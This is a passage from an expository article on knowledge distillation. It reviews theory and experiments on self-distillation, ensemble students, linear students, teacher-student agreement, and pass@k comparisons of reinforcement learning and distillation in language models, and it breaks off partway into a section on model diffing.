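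The inequality does not prevent the student from gaining a capability that it can work out from what remains. Suppose that a developer removes all advice on chess strategy from the teacher's outputs but leaves the rules. Good play follows from the rules, so in Shannon's sense there is no uncertainty about it, and the relevant mutual information is zero whether the student plays brilliantly or not at all. AlphaZero reached superhuman play starting from only the rules, using thousands of hours on specialised chips.

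Whether a removed capability stays removed therefore depends on how much computation and training it would take to rebuild. Finzi and colleagues define a conditional form of epiplexity, which is the structure in some data for a learner that already has a given model. It could in principle measure part of what rebuilding would take, but they leave that use to future work. Any such measurement would hold only for a stated computing budget, which someone trying to restore the capability may well exceed.

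## What distillation strengthens and what it leaves out

Self-distillation is the clearest case of distillation as reweighting. The student often outscores its teacher, although it usually sees the same inputs and receives no new information about the task. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) explains how this can happen in kernel regression, a classical method of fitting curves to data.

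### Fitting the same data again

Kernel regression fits a curve that passes near the data points, with a penalty for irregular curves. In effect, it splits the training labels into separate patterns and keeps a fraction of each:

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + c}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue of the pattern (not the teacher's weight in the loss, as earlier), and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. Smooth patterns typically have large eigenvalues and jagged ones small eigenvalues. The student fits the teacher's predictions by the same method, so it keeps only a fraction of what the teacher kept. With $c = 1$ and two patterns that start out equally strong, the arithmetic goes like this:

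| Model | Pattern with λ = 9 | Pattern with λ = 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (first fit) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Student | 0.81 | 0.25 | 3.24 |
| Student's student | 0.729 | 0.125 | 5.83 |

After three fits, the dominant pattern is nearly six times as strong as the other, though both have shrunk and no new pattern has appeared. A pattern absent from the labels would stay at zero no matter how many times the developer repeated the process.

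This is enough for a student to be right where its teacher is wrong. Suppose the right answer for some test input is positive, and that before any shrinking the dominant pattern contributes +2 and the weaker one −4. The teacher's output is 0.9 × 2 − 0.5 × 4 = −0.2, which is wrong. The student's is 0.81 × 2 − 0.25 × 4 = +0.62, which is right. If the right answer had been negative, distillation would have turned a correct output into a wrong one. Self-distillation therefore helps when the weaker patterns are mostly noise, and does harm when they contain something useful, such as a rule for rare cases.

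Mobahi and colleagues also prove that a single ordinary fit with a different kernel would give exactly the same curve. In the example, the new kernel would have eigenvalues of about 2.69 and 0.14 instead of 9 and 1. A developer could therefore get the final student without a teacher by choosing a different penalty at the start.

Treating $c$ as constant is a simplification. In the paper, each fit has to reach a fixed training error, so $c$ changes from round to round, and the solution eventually collapses to zero. When Mobahi and colleagues fitted noisy points from a sine wave, self-distillation first improved the curve and then made it too flat. ResNet image classifiers showed a similar pattern over more than ten rounds. Their accuracy on the original training labels kept falling, while their test accuracy rose and then fell. Stopping ordinary training early, at the same training loss, did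 not give the same test accuracy, so self-distillation is not equivalent to early stopping.

A pattern that shrinks to an eighth of its strength is still there, and a little more training may restore a suppressed ability in a neural network.

### What several teachers can pass on

Averaging the predictions of several models also reweights them, since it strengthens what the models share and weakens their individual mistakes. But a student trained on the average can learn features that no single teacher had.

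Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) prove this in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* for a simple neural network and data with what they call a multi-view structure, in which more than one feature identifies each class. Suppose a network can recognise a bicycle by its wheels or by its handlebars, and most pictures show both. A network that learns wheels first soon classifies nearly all the training pictures correctly. It can memorise the few that show only handlebars, and further training then does little to teach it what handlebars look like. Another network, with different random starting weights, may learn handlebars but not wheels.

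The average of the two networks responds to both features. A student that responds only to wheels can't match that average on every picture, so training keeps pushing it to respond to handlebars too. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) summarises the argument similarly: an ensemble learns more features than one model, and distillation makes the student learn the extra ones.

The resulting student has a feature that the wheels network lacked and another that the handlebars network lacked. Its combination of features is new compared with either teacher, but not compared with the ensemble, and both features were in the original training pictures. (This agrees with the data processing inequality, which limits the student to what its teachers hold jointly.)

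In Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem, the error rates depend on $\mu$, which in the bicycle example would be the share of pictures that show only one of the features. A single network gets about $0.5\mu$ of the test cases wrong, because it lacks the feature needed for about half of those pictures. The ensemble and the student distilled from it each get at most $0.01\mu$ wrong. If $\mu$ were 10%, the single network's error rate would be about 5% and the student's at most 0.1%.

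Self-distillation falls in between, with an error of at most $0.26\mu$. The explanation is that the student's starting weights favour one feature while its teacher may have learned the other, so about half the time the student ends up with both. On this account, self-distillation can add a feature the teacher lacked. The student learns that feature from seeing the training pictures again, not from the teacher.

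This conflicts with the kernel account, and Allen-Zhu and Li report some evidence on the disagreement. They tried self-distillation on nine kernel-type models, the kind that Mobahi and colleagues' theory describes best, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Accuracy rose in three cases and fell in six, though the comparison slightly disadvantaged self-distillation because each baseline was the best of ten models. But for ordinary neural networks, self-distillation improved accuracy in every case they tried. Shrinking weak patterns therefore probably isn't the whole explanation for neural networks, though it may well be part of it.

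Real ensembles also lose something in distillation. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, Allen-Zhu and Li obtained these accuracies with three of their networks:

| Network | Single model | Ensemble of ten | Student of the ensemble | Self-distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.66% | 76.85% | 73.74% | 73.14% |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.38% | 81.13% | 79.03% | 78.12% |
| ResNet-16-10 | 80.03% | 83.18% | 82.67% | 82.25% |

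The student recovered 40% of the ensemble's advantage with ResNet-34 and 84% with ResNet-16-10. Allen-Zhu and Li nevertheless argue that students learn most of the ensemble's features. For each network, they trained ten students of the ensemble and averaged them. With ResNet-28-2, averaging raised accuracy by only 1.4 points over a single student, compared with a 4.8-point gain from averaging the original models. The small gain suggests that the students had become alike, as they would if each had learned nearly all of the ensemble's features. But they could also be alike because they all missed the same features, and accuracy alone can't rule this out.

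### Where the training data don't reach

In the simplest kind of model, we can say exactly what a student misses. Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, studied linear classifiers, which multiply each input feature by a weight, add up the results, and answer yes if the total is positive. For an input $x$, the teacher outputs a probability, $\sigma(w_*^\top x)$, where $w_*$ is its list of weights and $\sigma$ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. The student trains on these probabilities by gradient descent.

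For each example, the gradient is

$$\big(\sigma(w^\top x) - \sigma(w_*^\top x)\big)\,x$$

where $w$ holds the student's weights. The part in brackets is a single number, so each step moves the student along the direction of $x$. All the steps together can't take it outside the span of the data, meaning the directions that combinations of the training inputs can reach. Suppose the inputs have $d$ features, there are $n$ examples in general position, and the student starts with all its weights at zero. Phuong and Lampert prove that it ends at

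$$\hat w = \begin{cases} w_* & \text{if } n \ge d \\ X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top w_* & \text{if } n < d \end{cases}$$

where the columns of $X$ are the training inputs. The lower expression is the projection of the teacher's weights onto the span of the data. With too few examples, the student learns the part of the teacher that lies in this span and nothing else.

For example, suppose the teacher's weights are (2, 3) and all the training inputs lie along the first axis, such as (1, 0). A student that starts at (0, 0) can change only its first weight, so it ends at (2, 0) and matches the teacher perfectly on the training data. But on the input (1, −1), the teacher's score is 2 − 3 = −1 and the student's is 2, so they give opposite answers.

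Phuong and Lampert consider only students that start at or near zero, but the same argument applies to other starting points. A student that starts at (1, 3) ends at (2, 3) because training changes only its first weight. It then matches the teacher on every input, including inputs unlike the distillation data. Someone who tested only the final student might conclude that distillation had transferred both weights, even though the student already had the second one.

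If a developer had first set the teacher's second weight to zero, making the teacher (2, 0), the student that started at (1, 3) would still end at (2, 3). A student that started at (0, 0) would end at (2, 0).

A developer can't protect a subject simply by never asking the teacher about it, because the student may learn it from the teacher's answers about other things. For example, the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) don't show the second feature alone, but together they span both axes, so the teacher's probabilities for them determine both of its weights exactly. A student that starts at zero learns both weights. Likewise, Hinton and colleagues' student learned to recognise 3s from pictures of other digits.

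Phuong and Lampert tested the effect of leftover weights using only 100 training pictures of the digits 0 and 1, each with 784 pixels. They took the student that gradient descent produces when starting from zero weights and added random weights in directions outside the span of the training data. All the students matched the teacher equally well on the training pictures, but those with larger random additions disagreed with the teacher more often on new ones.

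The theorem covers only linear models and "deep linear" networks, which stack several linear steps. Phuong and Lampert suggest that something similar may hold for nonlinear networks, but they don't prove it. In a nonlinear network, training on one subject can change weights that also affect the network's output on other subjects, so it is much harder to define what lies "outside the data".

### How closely students match their teachers

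A linear student with enough examples becomes an exact copy of its teacher, but a neural network student often doesn't, even when it has the same architecture as its teacher and could in principle match it perfectly. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measured how often student and teacher gave the same top answer on test images.

Distillation produced nearly perfect copies in an easy case. A small network trained on 200 handwritten digits reached about 85% accuracy, and was then distilled into an identical network using the standard digit set and several hundred thousand more images of characters. The student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of the test digits, and was no more accurate than the teacher. With a larger network, ResNet-56, on CIFAR-100, agreement stayed below 80% even with synthetic pictures added to the distillation data.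 A student of five such networks agreed with their average on 84.5% of the test pictures with ordinary training, and on about 86% with the best of many variations.

In the ResNet-56 case, the student was more accurate than its teacher when the distillation set was small, but lost this advantage as the set grew and the student agreed more closely with the teacher. A perfect copy can't outperform the original, so a student can be more accurate than its teacher only if it copies the teacher imperfectly. When the teacher was an ensemble, closer agreement usually went with higher accuracy.

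The student failed to match its teacher mainly because of the training process itself. Stanton and colleagues distilled a smaller network, ResNet-20, into another of the same design. After 300 passes through the data, the student agreed with the teacher on only 79% of the training pictures. After 5,000 passes, far more than is usual, agreement was 83.3%. They then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. With a quarter of the teacher's weights in the mixture, the student still arrived at a different solution, but with three eighths it reached nearly 100% agreement on the training pictures. Starting from the teacher's initial weights did not improve agreement on test pictures, which was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% from a random start.

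Raw agreement can also mislead, because two accurate models agree on many questions even if neither learned from the other. If one model is right 95% of the time and another 75%, they must agree on at least 70% of the questions. Stanton and colleagues therefore also trained students on a different teacher of the same kind. These students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did, so much of the agreement came from the shared task and training data.

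An agreement rate is also an average, so a high rate doesn't guarantee that the student has the one fact a developer cares about. A student that matches its teacher on 99% of test questions could lack a fact that a student with 77% agreement has.

### Replacing the teacher with a constant

In a controlled study first released in October 2025, Mason-Williams and colleagues went further and tested what a student would have gained without the teacher. One control is a model with the same starting weights that trains on labels alone, in a different order from the teacher. The other uses the uniform target mentioned earlier, with equal probabilities for all classes. They call this "random control distillation", but it is equivalent to label smoothing, a standard way of discouraging overconfidence.

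These are the accuracies for five of the tasks, with the best of three settings for each kind of soft target:

| Task | Labels only | Distilled | Uniform target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.2% | 95.4% | 95.7% |
| TinyImageNet (pictures, teacher trained on altered copies) | 64.0% | 64.4% | 65.7% |
| SpeechCommands (spoken words) | 87.0% | 88.7% | 89.2% |
| ImageNet (pictures, smaller student) | 68.0% | 70.3% | 68.4% |
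| TinyShakespeare (next character) | 57.4% | 58.3% | 57.8% |

The uniform target did best on the first three tasks, so the gains there are not evidence that the teacher transferred knowledge. The teacher did add something beyond the uniform target on ImageNet and TinyShakespeare.

To find out what the teacher passed on, Mason-Williams and colleagues separated the inputs the teacher got right from those it got wrong. Compared with the best control, distillation on TinyShakespeare raised the student's agreement with the teacher by just over 2 percentage points where the teacher was right and by up to 10 where it was wrong. Agreement also rose more on the teacher's errors in most settings with substantial transfer, and the gap grew as the teacher's weight in the loss increased.

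The loss function explains part of this. If $\alpha$ is the teacher's share of the loss and the label has the rest, the best probabilities for the student on a training example are

$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{label} + \alpha\times\text{teacher}$$

Suppose the teacher gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.7 and the right one 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the student's target is 0.63 for the wrong answer and 0.37 for the right one, so it learns the mistake. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the target is 0.35 for the wrong answer and 0.65 for the right one, so the student learns the correct answer from the label.

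Some teachers pass on almost nothing because they fit their training labels almost perfectly. Their probabilities are nearly identical to the labels, so a student trained on the same examples learns little from those probabilities. On TinyImageNet, teachers with 99.98% training accuracy raised agreement on errors by only about 0.2 points. Mason-Williams and colleagues then trained teachers on randomly altered pictures, which lowered their training accuracy to 84% but made them better on test pictures. These teachers raised agreement on errors by about 12 points.

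The imbalance is less alarming than it sounds. If a control model already agrees with the teacher on 95% of the questions the teacher gets right, distillation can raise agreement on those questions by at most 5 percentage points, while agreement on the teacher's wrong answers has far more room to rise. Shared mistakes are also better evidence of transfer than shared correct answers, which both models could have learned from the labels. A student can copy many of its teacher's mistakes and still be more accurate than it would have been without the teacher, as happened on ImageNet and TinyShakespeare.

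Mason-Williams and colleagues also planted a mistake. They trained a teacher on Shakespeare with every "the" changed to "tha", then counted how often each model completed "th" as "tha". The teacher did so 454 times. A student trained on labels alone and a student distilled with a teacher weight of $\alpha = 0.1$ each did so about 106 times. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the distilled student did so about 436 times. This is clear evidence that distillation can transfer a specific pattern, and that how much of it transfers depends heavily on the teacher's weight.

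The evidence on temperature is less clear. In a version with a smaller student, the largest increase in agreement on errors was 6.3 points at a temperature of 1 and 2.2 points at a temperature of 4, and agreement on correct answers hardly rose. The paper's loss formula omits the usual $T^2$ correction, although its text refers to it. If the experiments omitted it too, the higher temperature would also have weakened the teacher's influence, which could account for part of the difference.

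### From image classifiers to language models

Most of these results come from image classifiers, where transfer was weak. Large language models probably transfer more, because the probabilities they give their students differ substantially from a single correct answer. An image classifier can reach almost 100% accuracy on its training data, after which its probabilities add little to the labels. A language model normally can't, because many different words can continue the same sentence. The TinyShakespeare teacher predicted only 72% of its training characters correctly, and Mason-Williams and colleagues found the strongest transfer on this task.

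For the same reason, the finding about errors is harder to interpret for language. If Shakespeare wrote one word and the teacher predicted another that fits equally well, the study counts the prediction as an error, even though a student that copies it may have learned something useful about English. The models were also tiny by current standards and predicted one character at a time from a vocabulary of 65.

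Evidence is mixed on whether students that copy their teacher more closely perform better. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds a strong correlation between agreement with the teacher and the gain from self-distillation on small datasets, although agreement never reached 100%. For language models on reasoning tasks, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds only a weak correlation between agreement and performance, and a negative one on two sets of arithmetic word problems. This fits the idea that a reasoning student can benefit from training without reproducing its teacher's answers, but a correlation doesn't show where the benefit came from.

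The result also depends on the student's starting point. Stanton et al. and Mason-Williams et al. mostly used untrained students, whereas a language-model student has usually had extensive pretraining. Like the linear student that started at (1, 3), it can match its teacher on subjects that the distillation data didn't cover.

Regularisation also can't explain every gain. Tang and Yang's teacher models taught their students a table of random digits. A uniform target can't do that, although it may improve a student's accuracy on images.

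## Testing for new abilities with repeated attempts

Tang and Yang used invented tables to rule out prior knowledge, but researchers can't do that with a real subject such as mathematics. Instead, they give a model the same problem many times before and after training. If the model failed hundreds of times before training and succeeds afterward, it has probably gained an ability. If it was sometimes right before, it may only have become more reliable.

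### Accuracy and pass@k

Let $p_i$ be the probability that a model solves problem $i$ in one attempt, and let $N$ be the number of problems. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i, \qquad \text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

$(1-p_i)^k$ is the probability that $k$ independent attempts all fail, so pass@k is the expected share of problems the model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. With one attempt, pass@k equals accuracy.

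Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, the model solves the easy one with probability 0.5 and the hard one with probability 0.02. After training, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.001.

| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (accuracy) | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.508 | 0.502 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 256 | 0.997 | 0.61 |

Training has made the model more reliable on the easy problem and much worse on the hard one. The decline on the hard problem hardly affects accuracy, because the success rate there was only 0.02 before training, but it causes the whole drop in pass@256. On a single problem, accuracy and pass@$k$ always move in the same direction, as Kim and colleagues point out, because a higher success rate raises pass@$k$ for every $k$.

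In practice nobody knows $p_i$. The usual method is to collect $n$ answers to a problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ answers that include a correct one. With 10 answers, 2 of them correct, there are 252 groups of five. Of these, 56 contain no correct answer, so the estimate of pass@5 is 196/252, or about 0.78.

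### Reinforcement learning and distillation

The dispute over what these measures show began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which Yue and colleagues released in April 2025. They mainly studied reinforcement learning (RL) in which a program checks the model's final answers. Training then makes correct attempts more probable and incorrect ones less so.

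Their models came mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, plus Llama-3.1-8B. The tests covered programming, problems with pictures, and mathematics, including the AIME, a hard American school competition with 30 problems a year. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of mathematics problems:

| Model | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
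|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 steps of RL | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 450 steps of RL | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Accuracy kept rising during training, but the share of problems in the harder set solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell by about 5 points. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. An RL model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the RL model solved 20, including 19 that the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a model find solutions more efficiently but adds no fundamentally new reasoning.

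The paper's summary says that base models overtook RL models on every benchmark as the number of attempts grew, but not all of its figures support this. In its comparison of six RL algorithms, all six scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts. Scores there were above 96%, so the benchmark had little room to show a difference.

For distillation, they compared four versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B: the base model, the developer's own instruction-tuned version, an RL version called Oat-Zero, and the version that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The distilled model's pass@k curve stayed well above the base model's as the number of attempts increased. Oat-Zero started far ahead of the base model on AIME 2024 but eventually fell behind it. They concluded from this that distillation, unlike RL, brings in new reasoning patterns.

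This conclusion has much less evidence behind it than the one about RL, because it comes from a single distilled model. That model was also trained on hundreds of thousands of solutions from a far larger model, while Oat-Zero was trained using only its own attempts and a checker. Kim and colleagues therefore call the comparison "apples-to-oranges".

### New reasoning patterns or new knowledge

In May 2025, Kim and colleagues tried to find out what in the teacher's text had produced the gain. They used a smaller student, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and compared three models, including the student before distillation and DeepSeek's distilled version of it. They assumed the distilled version had acquired both reasoning patterns and new mathematical knowledge from R1.

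Kim and colleagues trained the remaining model themselves, using a method meant to teach it only reasoning patterns. They gave the base model 256 attempts at each of 7,500 training problems and discarded every problem it never solved. A stronger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, then wrote eight solutions to each remaining problem, and they trained the base model on up to four of the correct ones. Because the base model had already solved each of these problems at least once, they reasoned that the solutions shouldn't teach it new knowledge.

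This reasoning-only model reached 68% accuracy on MATH500, compared with 60% for the base model. With more attempts, its lead disappeared, and in places the base model overtook it. DeepSeek's model stayed ahead throughout. On AIME 2025, its pass@256 was 70.0% (21 of 30 problems), compared with 56.7% (17 problems) for the base model, and doubling the base model's attempts to 512 did not raise its score. The researchers therefore credited the wider range of DeepSeek's model to new knowledge.

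Kim and colleagues also tracked individual problems. The base model had solved 18 of the MATH500 problems between one and four times in 256 attempts. Of these, 7 dropped to zero correct answers after reasoning-only distillation, 3 after RL and 2 in DeepSeek's model. They interpret the losses as a sign that RL and reasoning-only distillation improve performance on the easier problems but worsen it on the hardest.

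Some of these losses are due to chance, however. If a model's true success rate on a problem is 1 in 256, it has a 37% chance of failing all of another 256 attempts, even with no training in between. If the base model solved each of the 18 problems between one and four times, in equal proportions, a second run would lose two or three of them. The losses after RL and in DeepSeek's model are no larger than that. The 7 lost by the reasoning-only model probably reflect a real decline, unless the base model solved most of the 18 problems only once.

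The three-model comparison can't easily separate knowledge from reasoning patterns. A student might solve a counting problem by listing every case, while the teacher solves it with a theorem that the student has never used. The problem would stay in the reasoning-only set because the student could already solve it, but the teacher's solution would still contain new knowledge. The two distilled models also had different teachers, and one was trained on at most 30,000 solutions while the other was trained on about 800,000. More examples, or harder ones, might explain the result just as well.

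Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, give evidence that a student can gain a lot from very little text. They collected all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, had R1 answer each once, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the answers, including the roughly 15% that were wrong. They compared this model with the base model and three RL versions that other groups had trained on 8,000 to 57,000 problems.

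| Model | AIME 2024, accuracy | AIME 2024, pass@8 | HMMT 2025, accuracy | HMMT 2025, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 16.8% | 46.9% | 1.9% | 10.0% |
| SimpleRL | 27.3% | 48.7% | 5.4% | 9.3% |
| ORZ | 41.9% | 65.9% | 20.9% | 38.3% |
| DAPO | 50.6% | 71.3% | 13.8% | 28.3% |
| Distilled on 920 answers | 61.2% | 82.7% | 34.6% | 65.0% |

Hu and colleagues attribute the distilled model's performance to two habits it learned from R1, trying different approaches and checking for mistakes. They used GPT-4o to count these habits in the models' answers and found them far more often in the distilled model's than in the others'. When they stopped the distilled model from writing words such as "wait" and "alternatively", its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to 50.3%, still about equal to the best RL model's. In one example it wrote similar remarks in Chinese instead. The distilled model had apparently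 learned more than a few stock words, but these results don't show whether it had acquired new reasoning features internally.

The 920 answers seem unlikely to contain enough new mathematics to explain such a large gain, so this result counts against the claim that only new knowledge helps. But Hu and colleagues stopped at eight attempts, and Kim and colleagues' reasoning-only model also led at first, losing its lead only with more attempts.

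### Training a model on its own correct answers

If RL only makes a model's existing good answers more common, a simpler method should work too: collect the model's correct answers and train it on those. Kim and colleagues tested this by collecting 256 answers to each training problem and fine-tuning on up to eight correct ones. They also trained the base model on correct answers from its RL version. These are the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with test results for a larger one:

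| Model | Training problems, 1.5B | Test problems, 1.5B | Test problems, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 64.0% | 62.6% | 54.9% |
| Base, trained on its own correct answers | 74.7% | 63.4% | 58.7% |
| RL model | 80.9% | 74.8% | 63.6% |
| RL model, trained on its own correct answers | 84.4% | 74.4% | 64.4% |
| Base, trained on the RL model's correct answers | 80.5% | 74.2% | 64.5% |

Training the smaller base model on its own correct answers raised its accuracy by 10.7 points on the training problems but only 0.8 points on the test problems. The test gain is smaller than the variation in the paper's baseline, which is 62.6% here and 60.6% elsewhere. Training the base model on the RL model's answers raised test accuracy by 11.6 points, almost to the RL model's level.

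This is hard to explain if RL only made the base model's correct answers more frequent. Both sets of training answers were correct and came from the same pool of problems, so in that case they should have been about equally useful. Kim and colleagues conclude that RL had produced better answers than any in the base model's output distribution. The contrast is weaker in the 3B model, which got about 40% of the same gain from its own answers.

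Yue and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion using perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to a text. For two AIME problems, they measured the base model's perplexity on 16 answers from an RL model. The values matched the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, so the RL model's answers were of a kind the base model already tended to write.

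The two findings are compatible, because perplexity averages over individual tokens and a solution depends on many choices in a row. Suppose a good solution requires ten good decisions, and the base model makes each with probability 0.5. It produces the whole solution about once in 1,024 attempts. If RL raises each probability to 0.95, the model succeeds 60% of the time. The base model could already make each decision, but it has only a 22% chance of producing the whole solution even once in 256 attempts. With twenty decisions, the base model would succeed about once in a million attempts and the RL model 36% of the time.

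In this example, reweighting produced what most people would call a new ability. Many of the base model's correct answers would have reached the right result despite poor decisions, and training on them would reinforce those decisions too. This may be why training the base model on its own answers helped so little, though Kim and colleagues did not identify what made the RL model's answers better.

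The result means that distillation can greatly improve a student even when its teacher began as an identical copy of it. The teacher had learned only from its own attempts and a program that marked them right or wrong, and training on the teacher's text gave the student nearly all of the improvement.

### How far to trust the test

The softmax function never gives a token zero probability, so a model could in principle write any answer. With unlimited attempts, every model would solve every problem that has a written answer. The trained model in the two-problem example scores 0.61 at 256 attempts, but it would reach the earlier model's 0.997 after about 5,200 attempts.

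Saying that a model "can solve" a problem therefore requires a threshold. Kim and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if all 256 attempts fail, which shows with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1.2%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 failed attempts. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 28% chance of failing all 256 attempts, in which case the test would wrongly classify the problem as beyond it.

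This also matters for claims that distillation has removed an ability. Suppose a model still succeeds at a dangerous task 1.2% of the time. A developer who tries 256 times may never see it succeed, while a user who can recognise a good answer would need about 83 attempts on average to get one.

The settings used to generate answers can also rule out answers to which the model gives some probability. Yue and colleagues sampled each token only from the most probable ones, which together made up 95% of the probability, and Kim and colleagues sampled only from the 50 most probable. An answer that needs an excluded token will never appear, no matter how many attempts the model gets. Kim and colleagues also drew more varied answers from the base model than from DeepSeek's model.

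Attempts can also differ in length. On AIME 2024, Hu and colleagues' distilled model wrote about 14,000 tokens per answer and the base model about 1,150, so eight attempts by the distilled model produced as much text as roughly 97 by the base model. Giving both models the same number of attempts is a reasonable way to compare what they can do in one answer, but it gives the distilled model much more computation.

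Guessing becomes a problem as the number of attempts grows. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guesser has a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. A model can often do better because it can rule out most of these numbers without solving the problem.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems and the RL model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed easily guessed problems, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one unclear case. They found the same overall pattern in programming, where a model is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the base models' high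 scores, although the AIME check covers very few problems.

A correct answer may also be memorized. For instance, if the teacher was trained on the benchmark, distillation could have passed the answers on to the student.

### Evidence from 2026

Later work has mostly challenged the claim that RL adds nothing. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that pass@256 can fall even while a model is learning to solve new problems. RL typically gives a model about eight attempts at each training problem. If the model succeeds once, its success rate is probably around 1 in 8, which makes at least one success in 256 attempts almost certain. Further training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it can narrow the range of answers the model gives and so reduce its chances of solving other problems.

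They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the MATH training set. Between the fifth pass and the last, accuracy on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but more went from solvable to unsolvable. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. Because these problems have no correct attempts to reward, training on them can only make the failed answers less probable.

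This weakens Yue and colleagues' argument, because an overall decline can hide real gains. Researchers need to count the problems a model newly solves separately from those it no longer solves. They also need to allow for chance, since a problem with a low success rate may be solved in one test but not in another.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reported such counts for a model that could search a small set of documents. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then that person's nationality. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the base model solved 77 and the RL model solved 81. A third model, trained to imitate expert solutions to the same training questions, solved only 73. These solutions came from human annotations, not a teacher model, but the training worked in the same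 way as sequence distillation.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL extended what the model could do and that imitation reduced it, but the numbers are too small to settle this. The RL model gained five questions and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split at least that unevenly about 22% of the time. The imitation-trained model also solved 89 of 100 mathematics problems, compared with the base model's 84, although its training included no mathematics. That unexplained gain of five is larger than the net gain of four that Zhai and colleagues credit to RL. They explain the RL result as the model coming to prefer search strategies that more often lead to a correct answer, which is itself a form of reweighting.

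Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) report the result most relevant to distillation in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They combined RL with a very small amount of teacher text. In each of three rounds, they found problems that the student solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to between 20 and 43 of them, and then continued with RL. Across five models and three benchmarks, this method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points.

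The trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts. They failed all 256 attempts on 38 problems that the base models had solved. Chance would produce roughly equal gains and losses, so most of the change must have another cause.

Some of the gain may have little to do with reasoning, because the starting scores are suspiciously low. One of the five models, an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1, solved only 10.0% of the AIME 2025 problems in 256 attempts. In Kim and colleagues' test, DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model solved 70.0% of the same problems. A limit on answer length or an unsuitable prompt could explain the difference. If so, the students may have gained partly by learning to give their answers in the required form. Cai and colleagues compared their method only with the base models and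 ordinary RL, so the teacher's solutions and the choice of RL problems could each have contributed to the gain.

Even so, the experiment suggests another explanation for Kim and colleagues' result. Their reasoning-only training left out problems that the student had never solved. Cai and colleagues deliberately included such problems, and Hu and colleagues did not filter theirs. A student may learn to solve more problems when it is trained on a teacher's solutions to problems just beyond its current ability, whether those solutions add new knowledge or only improve its use of existing knowledge. Researchers could test this directly by distilling two equal-sized sets of solutions from one teacher, one for problems that the student sometimes solves and the other for problems that it never solves.

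## Comparing a model's internal features before and after distillation

Sampling a model repeatedly tests only its answers. If a student starts checking its results after distillation, its answers can't show whether it formed a new internal feature for this or made more use of one it already had. Researchers try to find out through model diffing, which compares the internal representations of two models to see what changed.

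### How model diffing works

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token in the text. Most model diffing assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, called a feature, and that the activations at any one token are roughly a sum of the few features relevant to that token.

To compare a student with the model it started from, researchers run both on the same text and record the activations from one layer, usually near the middle. They then train a crosscoder, a network that learns one shared dictionary of features for the two models. Anthropic's Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced crosscoders in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, which they described as preliminary work. For each token $x$, the crosscoder calculates how strongly each feature $j$ is present,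 $f_j(x)$, and rebuilds both sets of activations from these strengths:
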